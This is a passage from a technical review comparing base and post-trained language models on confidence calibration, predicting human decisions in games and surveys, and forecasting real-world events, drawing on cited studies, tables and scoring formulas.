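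Some of this evidence favours rescaling. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were nearly all close to 100%, yet their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, the highest of any method. The small differences between these probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. Plaut and colleagues likewise found that chat models' right answers tend to have higher token probabilities than their wrong ones. For such a model, a temperature fitted on similar questions recovers usable probabilities. It also keeps any accuracy that post-training added, so the corrected chat model may well be more useful than the base model. A user with a few hundred labelled questions can compare the two models' Brier scores to choose between them.

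Training a model to report its confidence might teach it to recognise its own errors. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested what such training teaches. The study trained each of ten open-weight models, both base and chat, to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics never appeared in training. Before this training, the models' estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73.

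Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, one model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model's confidence was far too high on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models whose confidence had learned to track accuracy in arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when they were tested on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the trained confidence was to consistency.

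An answer that a model gives every time is usually right, so consistency is a useful guide. But the model's token probabilities already reflect that consistency. On questions unlike those it was trained on, a retrained confidence score therefore mostly duplicates what a user could compute from the chat model's own probabilities, and it will fail to flag errors that the model makes consistently. The agents' gains probably have the same limit, because their training and test tasks were closely related.

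For these consistent errors, post-training could destroy information that no repair of the chat model can recover. If the base model split its probability evenly between two answers and post-training moved 99% of it to the wrong one, the chat model's probabilities would look the same as on a question it knows well. Rescaling would treat the two questions alike, and so would a trained confidence score that follows consistency. The base model's even split would still show uncertainty. However, a base model can also put just as much probability on a wrong answer as the chat model does. Yax and colleagues mostly report averages over base and chat models together, so their experiment does not show how often the base model was uncertain when the chat model was consistently wrong.

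## Predicting what people will choose or say

When a model predicts what people will do, the right answer can be to divide its probability between several options. If 60% of players accept a certain offer, the best probability of acceptance is 60%, however much the model has learned about players in general. On a factual question, a divided probability means the model is uncertain, and more knowledge would let it settle on one answer. Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies of people's actual choices, at least where their writing reflects what they do and think, while reward training pushes it towards the best-rated response. Base models should therefore predict people better than chat models do. They are far better in some tasks, but chat models are better in others.

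### Choices in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models, each pair from a single developer. (They call the chat models "aligned".) The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects.
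- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller describes products of high or low quality, and the person decides whether to buy.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals, and the person accepts, rejects or trades with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games:** the players choose between two moves at the same time, ten times in a row, and a table gives the payoffs. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate.

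Each prompt contained the rules and the game so far, and ended where the next token should be the decision, such as "accept" or "reject". The researchers took each model's probabilities for the possible decision tokens and rescaled them to sum to one. They then correlated these probabilities with people's decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

Base models predicted better than chat models in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. In bargaining, for example, the correlation was 0.45 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and −0.03 for its chat version. The base models' advantage tended to grow with model size.

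The prompt format explains only part of the base models' advantage. In the main comparison, each chat model received its own chat template and each base model received plain text. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Telling the models to predict what a participant had decided made no difference. With that instruction, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

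However, base models needed a suitable prompt. Four of the wordings that Shapira and colleagues tried left too few usable pairs to compare. Two of them replaced the structured ending with a plain one such as "Answer:", and the total probability assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The main result also excludes 245 of the 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Base models still won by 380 to 100 without these filters, though the filters enlarged their advantage.

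A higher correlation doesn't imply better calibration. Suppose people accept 30% of stingy offers and 80% of generous ones, and see equal numbers of each. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a correlation of 0.50 with individual decisions, because it gives the same probability to everyone who sees the same kind of offer. A model that gives 90% and 95% has the same correlation, although it overestimates acceptance by 60 percentage points for stingy offers and 15 for generous ones. The base models' probabilities may therefore need rescaling before anyone uses them as forecasts.

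Correlation can also fall when probabilities crowd near 0% and 100%, so rescaling them with a temperature might recover some of what the chat models lost. That is unlikely to fix a model like the Llama 3.1 70B chat model, whose correlation in bargaining was −0.27. In these games, many chat models also lost the useful ranking of answers that chat models tend to keep on factual questions even when they are overconfident.

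All the human players played against language models. In the first three games they saw only a name such as "Alice", and in the matrix games the experimenters told them that the other player might be a human or an AI. They may still have made different decisions than they would against people, because people would send different messages and use different strategies.

### Where chat models predicted better

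Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on matrix games played only once and on choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7. They analyzed the first round of the repeated games separately. The table lists base-model wins first and chat-model wins second. The number of usable pairs varies.

| | All rounds | First round or single decision | Later rounds |
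|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | not tested | not tested |
| One-shot matrix games | | 14–57 | |
| Lotteries | | 28–62 | |

Chat models won by 4.1 to 1 on the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. These results come from different datasets, and the researchers compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who chose each option rather than with individual decisions. The first-round results are a cleaner test because they come from the same games as the base models' wins, but only the bargaining margin is clearly larger than chance would produce.

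### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias", in which post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. Raters reward cooperative, fair and polite responses, but players who have a history with each other also bluff and retaliate.

The reward formula given earlier implies that a small difference in raters' approval could greatly change the model's probabilities. If 40% of players retaliate after an opponent cheats them, a calibrated base model would give retaliation a 40% probability. If raters' average reward for retaliating is 0.2 lower than for forgiving, training with $\beta$ = 0.1 would cut that probability to about 8%.

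This account fits the repeated games better than the one-shot games. "Normative" can mean what people approve of or what maximizes a player's payoff according to game theory. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, betrayal maximizes a player's payoff, but most raters would presumably prefer cooperation. Across the one-shot games, chat models' predictions correlated more strongly with the game-theoretic solution than base models' did (0.41 on average, against 0.28), and people's choices also correlated fairly well with it (0.62). Approval therefore probably doesn't explain why chat models did well in the one-shot games.

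A simpler explanation is that post-training makes models better at working through a problem that the prompt states in full. Shapira and colleagues suggest something similar for the lotteries, and add that one-shot games are common textbook examples. They leave open which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage. Base models may be better at continuing a pattern in a player's earlier choices, which would help only after the first round. Chat models did better on the one-shot games and lotteries, so post-training can't simply have damaged the models' general ability.

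### Opinion surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and compared the probabilities of the option letters with the shares of people who chose each option. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public less well than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with moderate views and lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

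A model's predictions can be close to public opinion even if the model has no knowledge of it. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. Total variation distance scores a prediction by the share of probability that would have to move to match the real distribution. A model that gives every option 25% has a distance of 0.2, while one that correctly identifies the most popular answer but puts 100% on it has a distance of 0.6.

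*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the letters and order of the options strongly affected the answers. When the answers were averaged over different orders, those of the base models were nearly uniform, and models were on average no closer to the US population than a uniform guess. The paper argues that a model's apparent similarity to some group often means only that the group's own answers are evenly spread.

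The objection is weaker for some later models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models answer 59 Pew questions about economics in free text, as if in an interview, so option letters could not influence them. A second language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that described the respondent as, for example, a Democrat or a Protestant. For the base models, the differences between the simulated groups correlated with the real ones at 0.61 to 0.75, though they were only about 70% as large. Merely uniform answers would not have differed between groups. For the chat models, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.59 and the differences were about twice as large as the real ones, which suggests stereotyping.

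### Simulating respondents or asking for percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the models to write down the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives each method's average total variation distance (lower is better). A uniform guess scored 0.271.

| | Simulated respondents: base | Simulated respondents: chat | Written percentages: base | Written percentages: chat |
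|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at simulating respondents, but by this measure they barely improved on a uniform guess. They clearly beat it on a measure that gives a smaller penalty for near misses, such as confusing "somewhat" with "very". Asking the chat model for percentages was the most accurate method for the two larger pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger chat model from Anthropic, did better still, scoring 0.142.

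The difference makes sense because "What share of Americans would say this?" is a factual question with one correct answer. A chat model can know that answer without being able to answer like a random member of the public. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They had it answer Pew questions as a series of fictional people. When they asked the same fictional person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked once for the percentages. Varying the option order, phrasing and prompt layout reduced the distance for the simulated answers to 0.36.

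A higher temperature could not fix this. In some simpler tests, GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, but its top two logits differed by more than 14. Turning that gap into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues measured the problem at each training stage of OLMo 2, using five tests of this kind. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the increase. More training does not by itself cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code did slightly better than the original base model.

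### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on the answers of 22 groups of Americans to 3,229 questions. They used the KL divergence between the real answer shares and the model's probabilities for the option letters as the loss. They tested the models on Pew questions that were not in the training data and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, which counts a miss by three steps on a scale as worse than a miss by one.

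| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model was hardly better than a uniform guess and the chat model was far worse. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the difference between them on the Pew questions, which suggests the chat model had kept most of the relevant knowledge. On the less familiar survey, the base model remained the better starting point.

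The training target matters a great deal. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model to predict only each group's most common answer, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, little better than without training. This may help explain why later results conflict. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that three of four models gave less varied answers than people did, and that training on more survey responses brought the variety close to the human level. (The paper's "base models" are the starting points for its fine-tuning and may already have had post-training.) By contrast, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training removed half the spread of answers across cultures, and that fine-tuning on surveys then raised accuracy but reduced the spread further. Western, rich and democratic populations kept 70% to 87%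 of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%.

Even a fine-tuned model may be too inaccurate to replace a survey. In a preregistered test on 22 new questions, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that two fine-tuned models were better than an untuned model at predicting how much people's answers would vary, but no better at ranking the questions by average answer. For almost every question, the distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the real one.

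### Which questions about people favour a base model

The case for using a base model is stronger when people disagree more. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of opinions, judgements and choices, and scored models from 0 for a uniform guess to 100 for a perfect match. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and became a loss when the entropy of people's answers exceeded about 80% of its maximum, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76% to 24%. The researchers used base models' token probabilities but had chat models write percentages, which they had found to work better for chat models, so the base models' advantage on divisive questions doesn't come from using a poor method to get the chat models' predictions.

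Averaged over all questions, though, the best chat models were well ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Scores rose with model size, and the strongest models have no public base version. A user who wants to know what share of a population holds some view should usually ask a strong chat model for percentages. The same applies to predicting what people will choose in self-contained problems, such as picking between two lotteries.

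A base model is better for producing many individual replies that vary as people's do, or for predicting someone's next move in an interaction that has a history. It may also help predict attitudes that people disapprove of, but the evidence is indirect. Hu, Baumann and colleagues found that even the best chat models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, but they break down results by dataset only for the top five models, all of them post-trained.

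Training a model on past answers to similar questions, where they are available, can matter more than whether it is a base or chat model, or even than its size. In Suh and colleagues' tests on new Pew questions, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter base model had a distance of 0.106 (lower is better), compared with 0.138 for an untuned base model ten times as large.

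## Forecasting real events

A question such as whether a government will fall by June concerns events after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for base-model calibration assumes that the training text gives the right answers, which it cannot do for future events. Only tests can show whether a base model's probabilities forecast events well, and researchers have run few of them. The strongest forecasting systems of 2026 use post-trained models that search the news and reason before they answer.

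### Early attempts with GPT-3 and GPT-4

The first experimenters tried to read forecasts directly from token probabilities. One method ends the prompt with a question such as "Will the central bank raise interest rates in March?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Another compares the likelihoods of the statements that the bank will raise rates and that it will not. The negative statement contains an extra word, which tends to lower its likelihood regardless of what the bank will do.

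*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) mentions a 2022 attempt to have GPT-3 answer yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, after seeing a few solved examples. One forecaster tried several ways of prompting GPT-3 but gave up in February 2023 because the probabilities were mediocre. OpenAI offered both base and feedback-trained models under the GPT-3 name, so early "GPT-3" results do not always come from a base model.

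In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 to state probabilities for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where users write and bet on questions. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it rated at 20% happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events it rated at 80% happened 60% to 75% of the time. Many of the questions were poor tests of forecasting, such as whether the person asking would reach a New York airport by 2 p.m.

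In the comments, one reader blamed post-training and expected a base model to be better calibrated. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because a model that imitates writers perfectly also copies their bad forecasts and their habit of rounding to the nearest 10%. The reader thought it was more promising to write the opening of a story about the situation, sample many continuations, and count how many include the event. This method would still require a representative opening and training stories that aren't biased towards certain endings.

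Another comment cited a three-month Metaculus tournament in 2023, in which GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the human forecasters' was 0.07. GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly different from answering 50% every time. Both tests used the chat version of GPT-4, so neither shows how its base model would have done.

### Where AI forecasting stands

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, generates "dataset questions" automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting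 sites.

The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and produce the final number. A one-sided test of the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute had reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

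Finding no difference does not prove equality, and the comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024. The institute extrapolates from these to newer questions, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Systems can also do well on market questions by repeating the market's price. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

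Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professionals and bots answer the same new questions and cannot see each other's forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The score on each question is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for the actual outcome}}{\text{professionals' probability for the actual outcome}},$$

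so a gap of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome 60.16% instead of 60%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals' lead was 20 points, which is like 60% against 49%. They still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten finished above every bot.

Much of the bots' accuracy comes from things a raw base model lacks. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the previous tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Metaculus also ran its own bots, which typically search the news, write out their reasoning, forecast five times and combine the results. In eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the version that reasoned more always scored higher. GPT-5.1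 averaged 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. This is a problem for using base models, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that writing out reasoning can worsen their calibration.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bot makers also adjust their forecasts by averaging several, recalibrating the result and keeping it within fixed limits. It estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of "base model progress", but it uses "base model" to mean whichever model the bot runs on, usually a chat model.

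### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. They choose questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, show the model only information from before the outcome, and reward its forecast with a proper scoring rule. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model, trained this way on prediction-market questions, matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and became much better calibrated. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the same approach improved the Brier score of Qwen3 32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. The paper's "pretrained baseline" is the released Qwen3 32B, which had already been post-trained.

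Mantic, a forecasting company, described its methods in two guest posts for Thinking Machines Lab, whose software it used for training. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) covered about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A separate system did the research in advance, and the model turned the findings into a probability.

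Mantic tested the model using Metaculus's baseline score, a logarithmic score scaled so that answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Giving every event the 18.8% rate at which similar questions had come true earlier would have earned 22.3 points, equivalent to a geometric mean of 58%. When the model didn't have the research and the special tools for building a forecast, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

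Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training with the log score was less stable. One likely reason is that the log penalty, unlike the Brier penalty, is unbounded. Mantic also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence.

By November, the company had moved on to numerical questions, such as how many ships would remain in the Persian Gulf on a certain date. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) describes an agent that does its own research and submits a probability distribution. Mantic used language models to write 45,000 training questions from the news, and built databases that return only what was available on a given past date. Mantic trained the agent from Inkling 2 Small and reports its progress as a gain over "the base model", which here means Inkling 2 Small before the forecasting training, whatever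 training it had already received. On 200 new questions, the finished agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

This time the reward did use the log score, which made it noisy. An honest forecast has the best average score, but each question has only one outcome, and on a single outcome an overconfident forecast often scores better. Suppose a company's sales follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A calibrated forecaster reports that distribution, and an overconfident one reports a standard deviation of 7. The overconfident forecast has a higher peak, so it scores better whenever sales land within about 8 of the centre, which happens 59% of the time. But its advantage is never more than 0.36, and when sales land 20 away from the centre it scores 1.72 worse. On average, it scores 0.16 worse.

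Mantic's own simulation had a similar result, with a larger penalty for overconfidence. The overconfident forecast scored higher in 60% of 250 simulated outcomes, but the calibrated forecast was ahead by 1.16 on average, equivalent to giving the outcome about three times as much probability. In training, most single outcomes would therefore push the model towards overconfidence, and a minority of large losses would push it back. With enough questions the average favors calibration, but a small batch may contain too few of the large losses.

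To reduce this noise, Mantic has several frontier models forecast the same question, combines their answers into a reference forecast, and rewards the agent partly for agreeing with it. If $p$ is the agent's forecast, $y$ the actual outcome, $f$ the reference forecast and $w$ the weight on the outcome, a mixed reward of this kind is

$$r = w \log p(y) + (1-w)\sum_k f_k \log p_k.$$

The second term does not depend on which outcome happened, so it adds no luck. It does pull the forecast towards the reference. If $q$ is the true distribution, the expected reward is highest at

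$$p_k = w\,q_k + (1-w)\,f_k.$$

The agent does best to report 65% when the weights are equal, the true chance is 70% and the reference forecast is 60%. The reference reduces noise but adds some bias, and the amount of bias depends on how good the other models' forecasts are. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a similar trade-off. It reports first training models to predict Polymarket prices, which are less random than outcomes, then switching to outcomes because the prices had their own limits and biases.

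Training a model to forecast may also improve its calibration on other kinds of questions. OpenForecaster is a version of Qwen3 8B trained with a reward that combined accuracy with the Brier score, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). The paper *OpenForecaster* reports that the better calibration carried over to SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, none of which ask about the future. If other groups can replicate this result, people who want calibrated probabilities could use a model trained this way instead of a base model, and keep the ability to reason and search.

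### Calibration without forecasting training

General-purpose chat models do much worse when they see only the question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six post-trained models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search results or market prices. It compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved yes. The table shows the results for events that resolved after June 2025.

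| | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The Claude models beat the constant forecast only slightly, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. Some of the questions may not have been real forecasts. Li and colleagues describe June 2025 as a conservative boundary, but in their list only Claude Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models had training cutoffs before it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff was January 2026, so its training data could have included some of the outcomes. Having seen outcomes in training would have helped the newer Claude models, yet Opus 4.1 scored best.

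The Brier score puts a limit on how well calibrated the smallest model can be. A standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues use, is

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the mean squared gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, here 0.216. Since resolution is never negative and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, its reliability term must be at least 0.018, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least 13 percentage points. No such minimum follows from the Claude scores, because a score of 0.19 could come from a well-calibrated model with little relevant knowledge or an overconfident model with more.

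Other tests measured calibration more directly, but their results differ. KalshiBench, a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, found that frontier models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the constant forecast, according to a summary by Li and colleagues. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that also uses Kalshi events but gives the models news, reported small calibration errors for many models. The extra information may explain part of the difference. Neither benchmark tests whether base models are better calibrated than their chat versions.

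### Forecasting from log probabilities

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) uses token probabilities to forecast events, though it may not show that they improve the forecasts. The system prompts GPT-4o for a probability and averages the numbers the model might have written, much like the digit-averaging method described earlier. It also uses the spread of those numbers to measure uncertainty.

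In February 2024 their software generated 150 statements about possible future events, and in October they checked which had come true. On 72 test forecasts, the system's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. However, the system also gave GPT-4o recent news and trends, and corrected its output with a function fitted on the other forecasts. The comparison uses a small sample and doesn't show how much of the gain came from the log probabilities.

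GPT-4o is also a chat model, so the result is not evidence about base models. Its token probabilities also don't directly measure the chance of the event. If GPT-4o gives "70" a 99% probability as the next token, the system's estimate before correction is close to 70%, and the 99% means only that the model would almost always write the same number again. Reading the probability of "Yes" after a question is a different method.

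One experiment suggests that chat models' raw probabilities make poor forecasts unless corrected. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024), the chat version of Llama 2 70B predicted how conversations such as negotiations would end. Forecasts from its token scores were worse than the probabilities it wrote out, and the paper calls correcting the token-score forecasts vital. The paper calls the uncorrected model "pre-trained", but again this means a chat model before the paper's own training.

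### Base and chat models compared on unseen outcomes

No published study appears to have compared how well a frontier base model and its chat version predict news events after the training cutoff. Developers keep most frontier base models private, so outside researchers couldn't run the test. The nearest evidence comes from older, smaller models making two other kinds of prediction.

The first is numerical series. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) writes a series such as monthly passenger numbers as text and has a model continue it many times. The spread of the continuations is the forecast. The paper measures accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numbers by adding up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities that the value falls below each possible threshold. The chat versions of Llama 2 typically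 had markedly larger errors than their base versions. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens less conveniently.

This evidence favours base models, but the task suits them especially well. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a series, and the prompt contains all the information needed for the forecast. A forecast about an election or a war, however, depends on facts that a model must find and weigh.

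The second kind of prediction is about the results of scientific experiments. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed models two versions of a recent article's abstract, the original and one altered to report a different result. They took the version with the higher likelihood per token as the model's choice. The models averaged 81% correct and human neuroscientists 63%. Base models did significantly better than their chat versions (p = 0.002).

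Here too the method favours base models, because post-training changes the likelihoods of texts directly and nobody asked the chat models to predict the result. The paper calls the models calibrated because they were right more often when the gap in likelihood was larger, which is discrimination in this report's terms. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that a small model trained on scientific text written backwards matched the experts, and a somewhat larger one beat them. Success on this test therefore may not require anything like a forecaster's reasoning.

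A clean comparison on news events would also have to account for differences in the models' training data. Post-training data can be newer than pretraining data, and one of dynomight's readers noted reports that GPT-4 occasionally knew about events after its official cutoff. A chat model might therefore beat its base model through memory alone. The same concern applies to any test on old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of superhuman forecasting based on such tests, because later information often leaks into the research tools.

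Models trained only on old text could be tested on decades of later events, if their developers could keep later text out of the training data. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, was trained only on text meant to predate 1930. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

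### What a base model could still add

A base model could supply a quick prior, or first estimate, before any research. Reading the probability of "Yes" takes one pass through the model, so a user can do it for thousands of questions. To be useful, though, the estimate has to beat a constant forecast. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, so answering 33% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.22. The Claude models in Li and colleagues' test beat such a forecast by only about 0.03 when they had no news to read. The published evidence does not settle whether a base model would do better or worse.

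A prior that is less accurate than the main forecast can still improve it if the two make different mistakes. Mantic found that the best combination of five forecasts took two from its trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model and Grok 4 were the hardest to replace, because they were accurate and their forecasts differed from the others'. For a mixture that gives weight $w$ to a base model and $1-w$ to a chat system, the Brier score is

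$$(1-w)\,B_{\text{chat}} + w\,B_{\text{base}} - w(1-w)\,D,$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose the chat system scores 0.18 and the base model 0.22. With equal weights, the mixture beats the chat system only if $D$ exceeds 0.08, a typical difference of 28 percentage points. With a weight of one tenth on the base model, 21 points is enough. Anyone with a few hundred resolved questions can calculate $D$ and both scores and see whether the mixture helps. Adding forecasters indiscriminately does not: in Metaculus's summer tournament, the team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while the top ten trailed by 0.26.

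Forecasters could also use base models to generate scenarios. They could have a model continue a news report dated several months ahead, read a hundred continuations, and look for developments that nobody had considered. The evidence for this is indirect. Base models gave more varied replies than chat models when simulating survey respondents, and sampled continuations worked well for numerical series. But nobody appears to have tested whether reading such continuations helps people forecast events.

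Chat systems already generate some scenarios. With Metaculus's standard prompt, the model describes one scenario that ends in yes and one that ends in no. In Mantic's March system, the model described several routes to an event and gave each a weight. A base model would be worth consulting for scenarios only if it produced ones that these systems miss.

Estimating a probability by counting stories is harder to justify. Even if the model wrote about each kind of future in proportion to its true probability, an estimate of a 5% chance from a hundred stories would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a person or another model would have to judge whether the event happens in each story. A forecaster can avoid these problems by using the stories only as a list of possibilities to research and taking the probabilities from a system with a tested record.

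## Why the probability of a text is not the probability of an event

A base model's token probabilities estimate how a text will continue. Anyone who treats them as the probability that an event will happen, or that an answer is true, assumes that people write things about as often as those things are true. Wagner and Abend argue in *Express Your Doubts* (2026) that this assumption is usually false, and that the sound way to get an event's probability from a language model is to ask the model to state it.

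### Three correct outputs for one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model must assign a probability to "heads" as its next word. Wagner and Abend use a similar coin to show that three different outputs can each be correct, depending on the task.

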